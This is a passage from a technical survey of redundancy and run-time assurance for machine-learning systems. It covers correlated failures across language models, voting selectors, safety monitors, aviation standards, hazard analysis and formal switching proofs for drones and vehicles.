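The average excess over all pairs was about two standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Part of this excess is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, because the calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard. But the researchers read about 650 faulty programs and found many shared mistakes. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same underlying mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

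A majority vote among three programs raised the average share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. To judge how useful this was, the researchers divided the actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have given. For three programs, the results were:

| What varied | Same for all three programs | Different for at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
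| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different language models helped most, different programming languages helped less, and changing the prompt made little difference. With five programs from one model, the figure fell to 0.24, so more attempts by the same model were a poor substitute for another model. The choice of models also mattered. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

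No combination beat the best single model. Voting among programs from the strongest pair solved 97% of the problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of those on which its programs had passed the basic tests. Most of the models were small or older, so current models would probably solve more of the problems, but a higher success rate alone would not make their remaining failures independent.

### How many models a group is worth

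A common way to express correlated errors is the *effective number* of models. Suppose *N* models have errors of the same variance σ², and every pair has the correlation ρ. The average of their errors then has the variance

σ² · (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*

The same variance would result from averaging

*N*(eff) = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

models with independent errors. If ρ is 0, all *N* models count in full, and if it is 1, they count as one.

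Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, applied this formula to seven language models that had answered 555 multiple-choice questions. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.285, which gives an effective number of 7/(1 + 6 × 0.285) = 2.58 models. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed 1/0.285, or about 3.5.

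The researchers also tested three small models that they ran themselves:

| | Seven published models | Three small models |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 2.58 | 1.79 |
| Best single model | 95.3% | 78.8% |
| Vote (most common answer) | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| Learned selector | 96.2% | 79.7% |
| Oracle selector | 99.8% | 90.3% |

The vote did worse than the best model in both groups. Four of the seven published models were right less than 80% of the time, yet their votes counted as much as the best model's. The effective number doesn't reflect these differences in accuracy because it depends only on the correlation.

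Nee and colleagues use the term "selector" for a weighted vote. The method estimates each model's accuracy *p* in a subject from other questions and weights the model's answer by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A model with 95.3% accuracy gets a weight of 3.0 and one with 63.2% gets 0.5, so the best model's answer usually wins unless other good models agree on a different one.

This method closed 67.7% of the gap between the plain vote and the oracle, but the best single model is a more useful comparison. The percentages correspond to 529 right answers for the best model, 534 for the learned selector and 554 for the oracle. The selector gained five of the 25 extra right answers possible, and that gain could be partly chance. The oracle's score also includes lucky guesses. If seven models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 87% of the time, but no real selector could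 reliably pick that one.

### Predicting shared failures from ordinary text

Measuring error correlation requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of it in ordinary text. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 language models and measured how different the models' responses were with a file compressor. For texts *x* and *y* with compressed lengths *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*), the distance is

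(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)))/max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

where *C*(*xy*) is the compressed length of the two texts joined together. If they compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 together, the distance is (180 − 100)/120 = 0.67. Texts with many patterns in common compress better together, so their distance is smaller.

This distance also depends on how often each character occurs. To correct for that, the researchers scrambled the order of the characters, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled distance didn't explain. The correction was essential because without it, a larger distance went with slightly *more* shared failures.

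They then compared the corrected distances with the models' shared wrong answers on ten sets of questions. The shared-failure score averaged 0.167 among the fifth of pairs with the most similar text patterns (0 is the level expected by chance) and 0.086, or 48% lower, among the fifth with the least similar patterns. When the pairs were sorted by the *meaning* of their responses instead, the two averages were almost the same (0.141 and 0.139). Two models whose responses differ in meaning can therefore still tend to make the same mistakes.

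After allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216. It was negative on all ten sets of questions but weak, explaining only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The distance could help a designer choose which combinations to test, but those combinations would still need testing. Tieman and Markou studied pairs of existing models and did not check whether a system built from dissimilar models works better.

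### Renewing models during operation

Starting with diverse models doesn't protect a system if faults or attackers later damage them one after another. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues therefore reload each model from a safe copy from time to time (*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, 2025). In their main design, three networks run at once and a voter needs two matching answers. If only two networks are working and they disagree, the voter gives no answer.

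They trained three networks of different designs on German traffic signs. On average, two networks shared 44% of the errors of whichever made more, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent. The researchers put this overlap into a mathematical model in which a network becomes damaged after 25 minutes on average and stops responding after another 25. Damage raises its error rate from 6% to 24%. Reloading one network every five minutes gave these reliabilities:

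| Networks | Without renewal | With renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two networks appear better than three because the model doesn't count a missing answer as an error. This ranking could reverse for a car that needs an answer at every moment. The model also gives three working networks a higher reliability when all three are damaged (0.927) than when only one is (0.882), which is implausible. The effect of renewal on a single network doesn't depend on that part of the calculation.

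In a driving simulator, Wen and colleagues damaged three detectors of the same family one at a time, after eight seconds on average. Without reloading, the car collided in 33 of 40 runs. With one detector reloaded every three seconds, the car never collided. On one route, reloading every nine seconds led to collisions in three of five runs.

Reloading a network undoes damage but restores the mistakes it learned in training, so the original overlap in errors remains. The test also favoured renewal in two ways. The simulator selected damaged detectors for reloading with a probability of two in three, although a real system might not know which ones are damaged. Damage also came one detector at a time, which often left two healthy ones to outvote the third. An attack that damaged all three at once would leave no healthy majority until at least two had been reloaded.

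### When the selector shares the weakness

The selector can also fail for the same reason as the models. If it uses the same camera as the primary detector, glare can make the detector miss a person and the selector rate the image as normal. Shared training data has a similar effect, because a confidence estimator trained on the same wrong labels as the classifier will assign high confidence to the classifier's resulting errors.

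The average performance of each part doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose low sun affects a tenth of the images, with these invented rates:

| Images | Primary is wrong | Selector misses an error |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun (10%) | 11% | 80% |
| All others (90%) | 1% | 10% |

The primary errs on 2% of all images, and the selector's miss rate averaged over all images is 17%. Undetected errors occur on 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.97% of images, almost three times the 0.34% obtained by multiplying those two averages. The selector misses nearly half of the primary's errors because more than half of them occur in low sun, where the selector works worst. Designers therefore have to measure the miss rate on the inputs that the primary gets wrong, not on a general sample.

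Selectors that compare models can also miss failures that the models share. When two detectors miss the same person, their agreement looks like confirmation that no one is there. When fog raises the error rates of both models from 2% to 10%, comparing their performance gives no reason to prefer either. An absolute limit on the error rate would reveal the problem if the correct answers became known in time, but the system would still need a fallback that works in fog.

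### Two frozen sensors that agreed

Two faulty sensors that agreed with each other contributed to the loss of an Airbus A320 on 27 November 2008. The aircraft, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, was on an end-of-lease check flight when it crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, so both stuck at almost the same angle.

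The pilots then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check that its automatic protection against stalling worked. The two stuck sensors kept showing a safe angle as the actual angle increased, so the protection did not intervene and the aircraft stalled.

Comparing three sensors normally exposes a faulty one because its reading differs from the other two. But when two sensors are stuck at the same value, the third gives the only correct reading, and a selector that trusts the majority can discard it. Flight computers did this on an Airbus test flight in December 1991.

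A rough calculation shows how much a shared cause can matter. If each sensor sticks on one flight in 100,000 and the sensors fail independently, at least two of the three will stick on about three flights in ten billion. If a tenth of each sensor's failures instead came from a shared cause, such as careless rinsing, all three would stick at once on one flight in a million, which is more than 3,000 times as often. Adding a fourth sensor of the same type, rinsed in the same way, would hardly reduce that figure.

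## How faults in the switching logic add to the system's risk

Even if a system's models fail on different inputs, its selector adds failures of its own. A safety assessment of the whole system must include the selector's failures as well as the models'.

### Three ways to a dangerous output

A system with one primary and one fallback can produce a dangerous output in three ways:

- The primary fails and the selector misses it.
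- The primary fails and the selector switches correctly, but the fallback fails too.
- The primary is working, but the selector switches needlessly and the fallback fails.

Let *p* be the probability that the primary's output is dangerous on a given use, *m* the share of those failures that the selector misses, and *b* the probability that the fallback fails after a correct switch. Let *n* be the share of good outputs on which the selector switches needlessly, and *g* the probability that the fallback fails after a needless switch. No two of the three cases can happen at once, so their probabilities add up:

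P(dangerous output) = *pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)*b* + (1 − *p*)*ng*

The table uses illustrative values of *p* = 0.001, *b* = 0.05, *n* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.002:

| Source of the danger | Miss rate 0.1 | Miss rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failure of the primary | 0.000100 | 0.000500 |
| Fallback fails after a correct switch | 0.000045 | 0.000025 |
| Fallback fails after a needless switch | 0.000020 | 0.000020 |
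| Total | 0.000165 | 0.000545 |

The primary model alone would produce a dangerous output with probability 0.001. The selector with the lower miss rate reduces that probability to about a sixth, and the other selector reduces it by less than half.

In this example, the fallback fails 25 times as often after a correct switch as after a needless one. A difference in this direction is realistic, because an input that makes the primary fail is often hard for the fallback too. After a real failure, the fallback may also start from a worse position, such as closer to an obstacle.

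A stricter threshold usually catches more failures but also causes more needless switches. Reducing the miss rate from 10% to 5% would lower the total by about 0.000048. The gain would disappear if the needless switch rate rose from 1% to about 3.4%.

A needless switch can be dangerous even if the fallback works as designed. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the car behind may hit it. Such accidents count toward *g*. With a miss rate of 0.1 and a needless switch rate of 1%, the system is more dangerous than the primary alone if more than about one in 12 needless switches causes harm.

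The third term also limits how much a better primary can help. If retraining made the primary ten times safer and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 0.000165 to about 0.000035, less than a fivefold improvement. Needless switches would then cause more than half of the remaining risk.

### When engineers may multiply the probabilities

Testing the primary and the selector separately and multiplying their average failure rates can understate the risk, as the low-sun example showed. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a special case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities.

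They started with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two independent channels. The primary channel is software of about 100,000 lines, too complex for anyone to claim it has no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is much simpler and hard-wired. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so a dangerous failure occurs only if both fail to do so when needed.

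If both channels were complex, engineers could not multiply their failure rates to get the probability that both fail, because some demands would be hard for both. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this probability is the product of the failure rates plus the covariance of the two channels' difficulties, so assessors would also have to know the covariance.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking whether the simple channel can fail at all, not how often it fails. They call a channel *perfect* if it will never fail in a critical way, however long it is in use. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and *q* the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument then has four steps:

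1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system can't fail.
2. If it isn't perfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does.
3. The system therefore fails at most when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
4. A fault in the simple channel is there on every demand or on none. If *p*ₐ and *q* are known, a failure of the complex channel on one demand says nothing about whether the simple channel has a fault.

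The probability of a system failure is therefore at most *p*ₐ × *q*. With *p*ₐ = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, it is at most one in 100,000.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their estimates may depend on each other. If the complex channel fails in a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood requirements that both channels share. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability *C* for all such shared faults and assuming that the system always fails if one exists. The limit then becomes roughly

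*C* + *P*ₐ × *Q*

where *P*ₐ and *Q* are the assessors' own estimates. They propose one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, the same as a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. They also consider a failure rate of about one in 10,000 the lowest that random testing can credibly support for the complex channel. With these values and *Q* = 0.01, the total is 1.1 in 100,000. Making *Q* ten times smaller would reduce it only to 1.01 in 100,000, because the allowance for shared faults makes up nearly all of it.

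The main objection is that nobody knows how to justify a value for *q*. A program either has a fault or doesn't, so "a 1% chance of being imperfect" isn't a frequency of anything that happens to that program. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating the program as a random pick from all those that the same development process could have produced for the task. Since nobody can produce thousands of such programs and count the faulty ones, the number remains an expert's degree of belief. Formal proof can strengthen that belief, but it only shows that the program matches its specification, which may be wrong. A single failure in testing rules out perfection. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, replaces the perfect channel with one that is only "quasi-perfect".

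The argument suits some selectors much better than others. The landing drone's altitude rule is short enough that someone could seriously claim it is perfect, although a wrong switching height would count as an imperfection even if the code had no faults. The traffic-sign selector missed 14.8% of the first model's errors, so it is certainly imperfect and its *q* is 1. The formula therefore shows no reduction in risk from using it, even though it catches most of those errors.

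The formula also covers only failures to act. A channel that shut the reactor down every hour would count as perfect, even if most of those shutdowns were unnecessary, so unnecessary switches require a separate calculation.

### Retraining the primary changes what the monitor catches

Measuring the monitor's performance only once is another way to simplify the calculation, but Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution illusory because the monitor's performance depends on the primary too. Developers would multiply the rate at which the primary gets into danger by the share of dangers that the monitor fails to stop, and update only the rate after each retraining.

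The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network drove a car through a town, and they saved five versions of the network during training. The monitor was conventional software that measured the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a laser scanner and triggered emergency braking. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed every trip and allowed the monitor to brake during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of crashes it prevented, so coverage depends on both detection and braking.

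The comparison between the second and fifth versions is the most striking:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

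In every kind of traffic, the fifth version was safer than the second by itself but crashed more often than the second with the monitor. The increase is small enough to be a rounding effect in default traffic, but it is 18% with twice the vehicles. Averaged over all four settings, the fifth version crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the monitor. A developer who assumed that the monitor's coverage was the same as for the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

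For example, suppose the old primary causes 100 dangerous situations, of which 80 are easy for the monitor and 20 are hard. The monitor stops 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so 24 accidents remain. If retraining removes 70 of the easy situations, the monitor's coverage falls from 76% to 43% of dangerous situations, but only 17 accidents remain. The system becomes less safe only if the new primary also creates more hard situations. If it causes ten easy and 30 hard ones, 25 accidents remain, one more than with the old primary, even though it causes 60% fewer dangerous situations.

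The simulated car became less safe at some stages of training, but with the monitor running, the fifth version crashed less often than the first in all four settings. In default traffic, the rate fell from 0.228 to 0.125 crashes per kilometre. All five versions were far more dangerous than a real car. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

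Their experiment also leaves out needless switches. The researchers recorded false alarms but did not let the car brake for them, so the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. With the fifth version in heavy traffic, false alarms occurred in 0.8% of time steps. At ten steps per second, that is one every 12 or 13 seconds on average, though several may belong to the same event. Braking hard at each one would make the third term in the risk formula large.

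Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers should assess the primary and the monitor together after every change to the primary. Vardal (2024) describes a process in which developers also recreate the monitors and update the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough.

Retraining the primary is less of a problem for a monitor that, as in Simplex, checks that the vehicle stays where the fallback can recover it. If the monitor's model of the vehicle is right, the fallback can recover from whatever the primary does, before or after retraining. But this guarantee covers only the hazards in the model, and a retrained primary may run into other hazards more often.

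### What the aviation standard requires

In 2021, the international standards organisation ASTM published a standard for run-time assurance (RTA) in aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21). It describes how to build a protective layer around a function that designers can't certify in the usual way. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the draft standard.

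The draft divides an RTA system into five parts:

| Part | What it does | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job without enough assurance | Primary |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the protective parts use them | |
| Safety monitor | Watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and decides who should be in control | Selector |
| RTA switch | Carries out the monitor's decision | Selector |
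| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Fallback |

Aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers must first work out which level the complex function's job requires, and all the protective parts then need that level. For example, if a neural network does a job that requires level A, the monitor, switch, input manager and fallback must all meet level A, but the network itself need not.

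Designers list every operating point at which they want to use the complex function, such as each combination of speed and sensor range. At each point, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's monitor works only in daylight and its fallback only below 12 m/s, the designers must either develop more monitors and fallbacks or forbid flights at night and at higher speeds.

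This kind of coverage differs from the one Terrosi and colleagues measured, because having a monitor everywhere doesn't show how often it works. Their simulated car had a monitor and emergency brakes at every point of every journey, yet up to 46% of the fifth version's crashes still happened.

When a system has several monitors, they can trigger different fallbacks at the same moment. For example, a monitor that keeps the aircraft inside its permitted area might signal a left turn while a collision monitor signals a right turn. The draft requires the safety monitor to send the switch a single unambiguous choice. It also requires designers to define clear priorities, but lets them decide what those priorities are. Nagarajan and colleagues list resolving such conflicts as a subject for further research.

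The protective parts must not rely directly on data from sources that lack sufficient assurance. The input manager can make such data usable by checking that they are valid and consistent with other readings. In every design, bad data must not be able to corrupt the monitor.

The monitor's high assurance requirement can apply to more of the system than designers expect. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* considers a monitor that receives the same prepared inputs as the neural network, such as data that other software has rescaled. A fault in that software could give both of them bad data, so the software needs the same high assurance level as the monitor. If the monitor instead has its own path from the sensors, the two paths can get out of sync, and the monitor may compare an output with the wrong input.

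Nagarajan and colleagues warn that the published standard may differ from the draft they describe. One visible difference is that ASTM's final scope requires the protective parts to meet the assurance level "dictated by a safety assessment process", which is looser than automatically matching the complex function's level. The final text may also differ on how the complex function's output reaches the monitor and the switch, because the working group was still discussing whether it should pass through the input manager. The draft's title was limited to the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, whereas the final title refers to aircraft systems in general. ASTM still notes that the standard was written with unmanned aircraft in mind.

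The standard's examples show that the right fallback depends on what designers mean by "safe". One example is a German cargo drone for flights over unpopulated areas. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the RTA system ends the flight so that it can't reach a populated area. This fallback protects people on the ground but not the drone or its cargo.

ASTM lists quick upgrades among the benefits of RTA, because developers can change the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the certification. Terrosi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution if the safety argument relies on a measured share of failures that the monitor catches. An upgrade can invalidate that number even if the monitor stays the same. Upgrades are easier to justify when the argument holds for any behaviour of the complex function.

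The general rules for aircraft systems are more demanding. As *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* describes them, when the protective layer needs level A, current processes require three things:

- The learned function must itself reach at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect all failure conditions of that function, under all operating conditions.
- No failure of that function may cause the monitor to fail.

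According to the paper, the last of these is achievable in principle by isolating the two parts from each other, but it is unclear whether a learned function can meet the other two. A selector with a miss rate of 10% would clearly not meet the second.

European and American airworthiness rules also require fail-safe design, which includes safety margins for unforeseen conditions. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* argues that this conflicts with a proposal from the car industry to tolerate more uncertainty in a model's output when the situation seems less risky. A selector that relaxed its threshold in light traffic would use up part of the margin. Its designers would have to show that the smaller margin would have no unacceptable effects under any foreseeable conditions. The paper adds that small reductions in margin in different parts of the aviation system can accumulate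 until the whole system is riskier than anyone realises.

### A hazard analysis of the protective layer

A probability formula includes only the failures that somebody has thought of. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, searched for others in the design of a hypothetical flight test. In this test, a neural network flies a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft that a human pilot flies. Three layers protect the wingman:

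- An RTA module adjusts the network's commands so that the wingman avoids the lead aircraft and stays inside the test area.
- An envelope monitor checks limits such as speed and angle of attack, and disconnects both the network and the RTA module if the aircraft exceeds one.
- A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

A control selector passes either the RTA module's commands or the pilot's to the aircraft.

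The method, *systems theoretic process analysis* (STPA), examines every signal between the parts of a system. For each signal, analysts ask what would happen if a part failed to send it, or sent it in the wrong situation, too early, too late, or for too long or too short a time. They then look for causes and write requirements to prevent them. Two parts can each work as designed and still create a hazard together.

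These are some of the hazards that the analysis found in the protective layer itself:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| RTA module sends an unsafe command | Wrong position data, or one part uses feet per second and another knots | Check inputs for plausibility and use the same units |
| RTA module reacts too late | Its calculation takes too long | Finish within part of the time available |
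| RTA module finds no safe command | Somebody turns it on when the aircraft is already too close to the other one | Check the situation and warn the crew first |
| Control selector passes on an unsafe command | The selector itself has a fault | Give control to the safety pilot by default |
| Envelope monitor doesn't switch | The monitor has a fault | Tell the pilot and switch to the pilot by default |
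| Envelope monitor switches needlessly | Noisy readings near a limit | Keep the network and the RTA module within the limits despite noise |
| Envelope monitor reports the wrong status | A display or software error | Correct the error or follow a contingency plan |

The last hazard could leave no one in control of the aircraft, because the pilot might believe that the automatic system was still flying. The risk formula has no term for this, since it assumes that either the primary or the fallback is in control after every decision.

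The layers can also interfere with each other. If the RTA module's collision-avoidance turn exceeded one of the envelope monitor's limits, the monitor would disconnect the module in the middle of the turn. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the RTA module to operate entirely within those limits. They also note that the module does not account for the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so it could avoid a collision by steering into turbulence that makes the wingman lose control. The safety pilot has to watch for this.

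The protective layers also share a source of data about the aircraft's state, so one wrong reading can cause errors in the network, the RTA module and the envelope monitor. The pilot provides the independent check in this design by looking out of the window.

The analysis improved the design on paper. For example, the analysts realised that if the crew enters a new boundary for the test area during the flight, the system has to check whether the aircraft is still far enough from that boundary to stay inside it. They also found that some parts needed additional feedback signals.

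The work by Hobbs and colleagues is limited because it describes a test that had not taken place and gives no probabilities. It also leaves the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms for the designers to set later. Many of the requirements end with the safety pilot taking over. The wingman stands in for an aircraft that would eventually fly without a pilot, so that aircraft's designers would need another way to handle each of those hazards.

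### Has the safety burden only moved?

One possible criticism of run-time assurance is that it only moves the difficult safety problem from the primary to the selector. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* gives good reasons for this view. Many monitors that look for unusual inputs are themselves learned models. A selector that has to make decisions under uncertainty can also become so complex that the protective scheme is at least as hard to assure as the function it protects.

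The selector's rules can also be a weak point because they depend on knowing where a learned primary performs badly. Developers often find this out while building the primary, and may do so less rigorously than the selector requires. A selector developed to level A could then switch according to rules based on level-C work.

The usual response to this risk is that switching moves the problem to a smaller component. At Sizewell B, it moved from 100,000 lines of software to a simple hard-wired system. The decision module for the Furuta pendulum needs only a few multiplications to check four measurements, whatever the neural network does. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* accepts that formal verification may be possible if engineers can specify the decision logic precisely, even if they implement it as a neural network.

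This reply is convincing when the selector can decide from a few quantities that it measures reliably, such as height, speed and distance, but much weaker when the selector has to recognise the same things as the primary. A selector that could reliably tell whether a detector had missed a person would have to be a good person detector itself, and would need much of the same evidence.

A small selector can also contain a serious mistake, because a short program can depend on as many assumptions as a long one. The memory rule on Qantas flight 72 was a small part of the flight-control software, and a braking limit of 44 metres is a single number. The difficulty in such cases lies in the assumptions about spikes or road surfaces.

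Needless switches add risk because the fallback can also fail. In the first example, the selector switches needlessly in 1% of uses, and the fallback fails in 0.2% of those, so the system would produce a dangerous output about 20 times in a million uses even if the primary never failed. To get below one in a million with the same selector, the designers would need a fallback that fails in fewer than one in 10,000 needless switches.

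## Proving, testing and measuring the switching logic

The risk formula takes the selector's miss rate as an input, so engineers have to establish it separately. They can sometimes prove that a selector never switches too late if it decides from a vehicle's position and speed. When the selector has to judge whether a network has interpreted a camera image correctly, they usually have to measure its miss rate on examples. Both kinds also need testing as software, because a correct rule can still run late or receive a wrong reading.

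### A proof for a patrolling drone

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) describe a programming framework for robots and use it to build a drone that patrols a city. The primary is an uncertified flight controller, and the fallback is a slower one designed to stay clear of obstacles. The framework generates the selector from two nested sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state the drone is allowed to be in, such as all positions clear of buildings. The *safer set* lies far enough inside it that a drone there can't leave the safe set for a while, whatever the primary does.

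The selector checks the state at a fixed period Δ:

- If the primary is in control and the drone could leave the safe set within 2Δ, the selector switches to the fallback.
- If the fallback is in control and the drone is in the safer set, the selector returns control to the primary.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

Desai and colleagues require the design to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
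|---|---|
| Timing | The selector runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often |
| Same outputs | Both controllers send the same kinds of command |
| Safe fallback | From any state in the safe set, the fallback keeps the drone in the safe set forever |
| Recovery | From any state in the safe set, the fallback eventually brings the drone into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ |
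| Safe return | From any state in the safer set, no command can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ |

Desai and colleagues then prove an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true. Either the fallback is in control and the drone is in the safe set, or the primary is in control and the drone can't leave the safe set within Δ. At each check, one of four things happens:

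1. *The fallback stays in control.* The safe-fallback condition keeps the drone in the safe set.
2. *The primary takes over.* The drone is in the safer set, so it can't leave the safe set within 2Δ, and the next check comes after Δ.
3. *The primary stays in control.* The check has just shown that the drone can't leave the safe set within 2Δ, and again the next check comes after Δ.
4. *The fallback takes over.* At the previous check the drone was safe for 2Δ. One Δ has passed, so one is left. The fallback runs at least once in that time, while the drone is still in the safe set, and then keeps it there.

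The last case explains why the selector looks two periods ahead. Suppose a drone can fly towards a wall at 5 m/s and stop instantly, and the selector runs a check every 0.1 seconds. At 1.3 metres from the wall, the primary keeps control because the drone can cover at most one metre in two periods. At the next check the drone may be 0.8 metres away, so the selector switches to the fallback. If the fallback takes the whole period to start, the drone stops 0.3 metres from the wall. A selector that looked only one period ahead would leave the primary in control at 0.8 metres, and the drone might then hit the wall before the fallback started.

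The argument depends on only two properties of the primary: how often it runs and which commands it can send. It also holds without the recovery condition, which only ensures that the primary gets control back.

This approach needs an accurate model of how the drone moves and position readings with known error limits. In the case study, the obstacles never move, the software knows them all in advance, and there is no wind. Other tools calculate the reachable states and design the fallback, so their results must also be correct. The sets must be defined carefully too. For battery protection, Desai and colleagues define the safe set as a charge above zero. Taken literally, this breaks the safe-fallback condition, because a drone high in the air with 1% charge is in the safe set but may not be able to land. Their switching rule is stricter and switches while there is still enough charge to land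 from the maximum height after two periods of the most wasteful flying. If landing took 10% of the charge and the two periods together took 2%, the drone would begin to land when its charge fell below 12%.

The timing condition failed in Desai and colleagues' own simulations. In 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres of flight, the fallbacks prevented 109 potential failures, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the selector switched correctly but the computer did not run the fallback in time. If the 109 don't include the crashes, almost a quarter of the necessary handovers came too late. The software used the timers of an ordinary operating system. The researchers believe a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tried one.

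Switching for protection made the system somewhat slower. The primary alone completed a test route in 10 seconds but sometimes collided. The route took 14 seconds with switching and 24 with the fallback alone.

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) uses a solver for logical formulas to check whether a selector samples the state often enough. Such a proof covers every instance of a scenario, but it applies only to the specification, so it would not have revealed that the drone's computer ran the fallback late.

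### Contracts between components

The patrolling drone has separate protected modules for planning a route, following it and monitoring the battery. Desai and colleagues show that the whole system has the guarantees of all its modules if each module is safe by itself and no two control the same output. Proving this is harder when one module's safety depends on what another is doing.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, use *assume-guarantee contracts* to prove properties of combined components. A contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about the other components hold. Two components together have property *q* if one guarantees *q* when *p* is true and the other guarantees *p*.

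One example is a rover that must never run out of power. One component chooses destinations, and another steers. The steering component guarantees that driving back to the last charging station takes no more energy than the rover has used since leaving it. The destination component can therefore use the battery level alone to decide when to turn back. Suppose the rover left the station with 100 units and uses at most two units per decision period. Once it has used 50, it must turn back, because after another period it could have only 48 units left for a return that could take 52.

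Only the steering component's fallback gives that guarantee, because its primary might take a longer route back. So when the destination component switches to its fallback, which sends the rover to recharge, the steering component must switch too. Phan and colleagues call this *coordinated switching*.

Without contracts, engineers would have to analyse every combination of primaries and fallbacks. Ten components with two controllers each have 1,024 combinations, each with its own recoverable region. With contracts they can analyse one component at a time, but they still have to show that the system is safe when all the fallbacks run together. Contracts can also make the system more cautious than necessary. For example, the rover turns round earlier than it has to if there is a short cut back to the station.

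### Checking a learned certificate during operation

Another kind of proof uses a *barrier function*, a number *B* calculated from the system's state. *B* must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. The closer *B* gets to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at zero it can't fall at all, so a system that meets these conditions everywhere never becomes unsafe. A neural network can learn such a function for a complicated system, but someone must then check that the function meets the conditions.

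Checking all possible states in advance quickly becomes too slow as the network grows. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tried this for one satellite approaching another. The check took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight units, but was unfinished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16. They propose checking during operation instead, and only the states that the satellite could reach soon.

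They prove that this gives enough warning under a timing condition much like SOTER's. If the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the fallback needs *h* seconds of warning, each check must cover the next 2ε + *h* seconds and finish within ε. The monitor needs only the limits on the controller's commands, not access to the controller itself.

In the satellite simulation, the average check took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available. This is promising, but the proof holds only if every check finishes on time. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the boundary where *B* is zero, which is also where a late warning is most dangerous.

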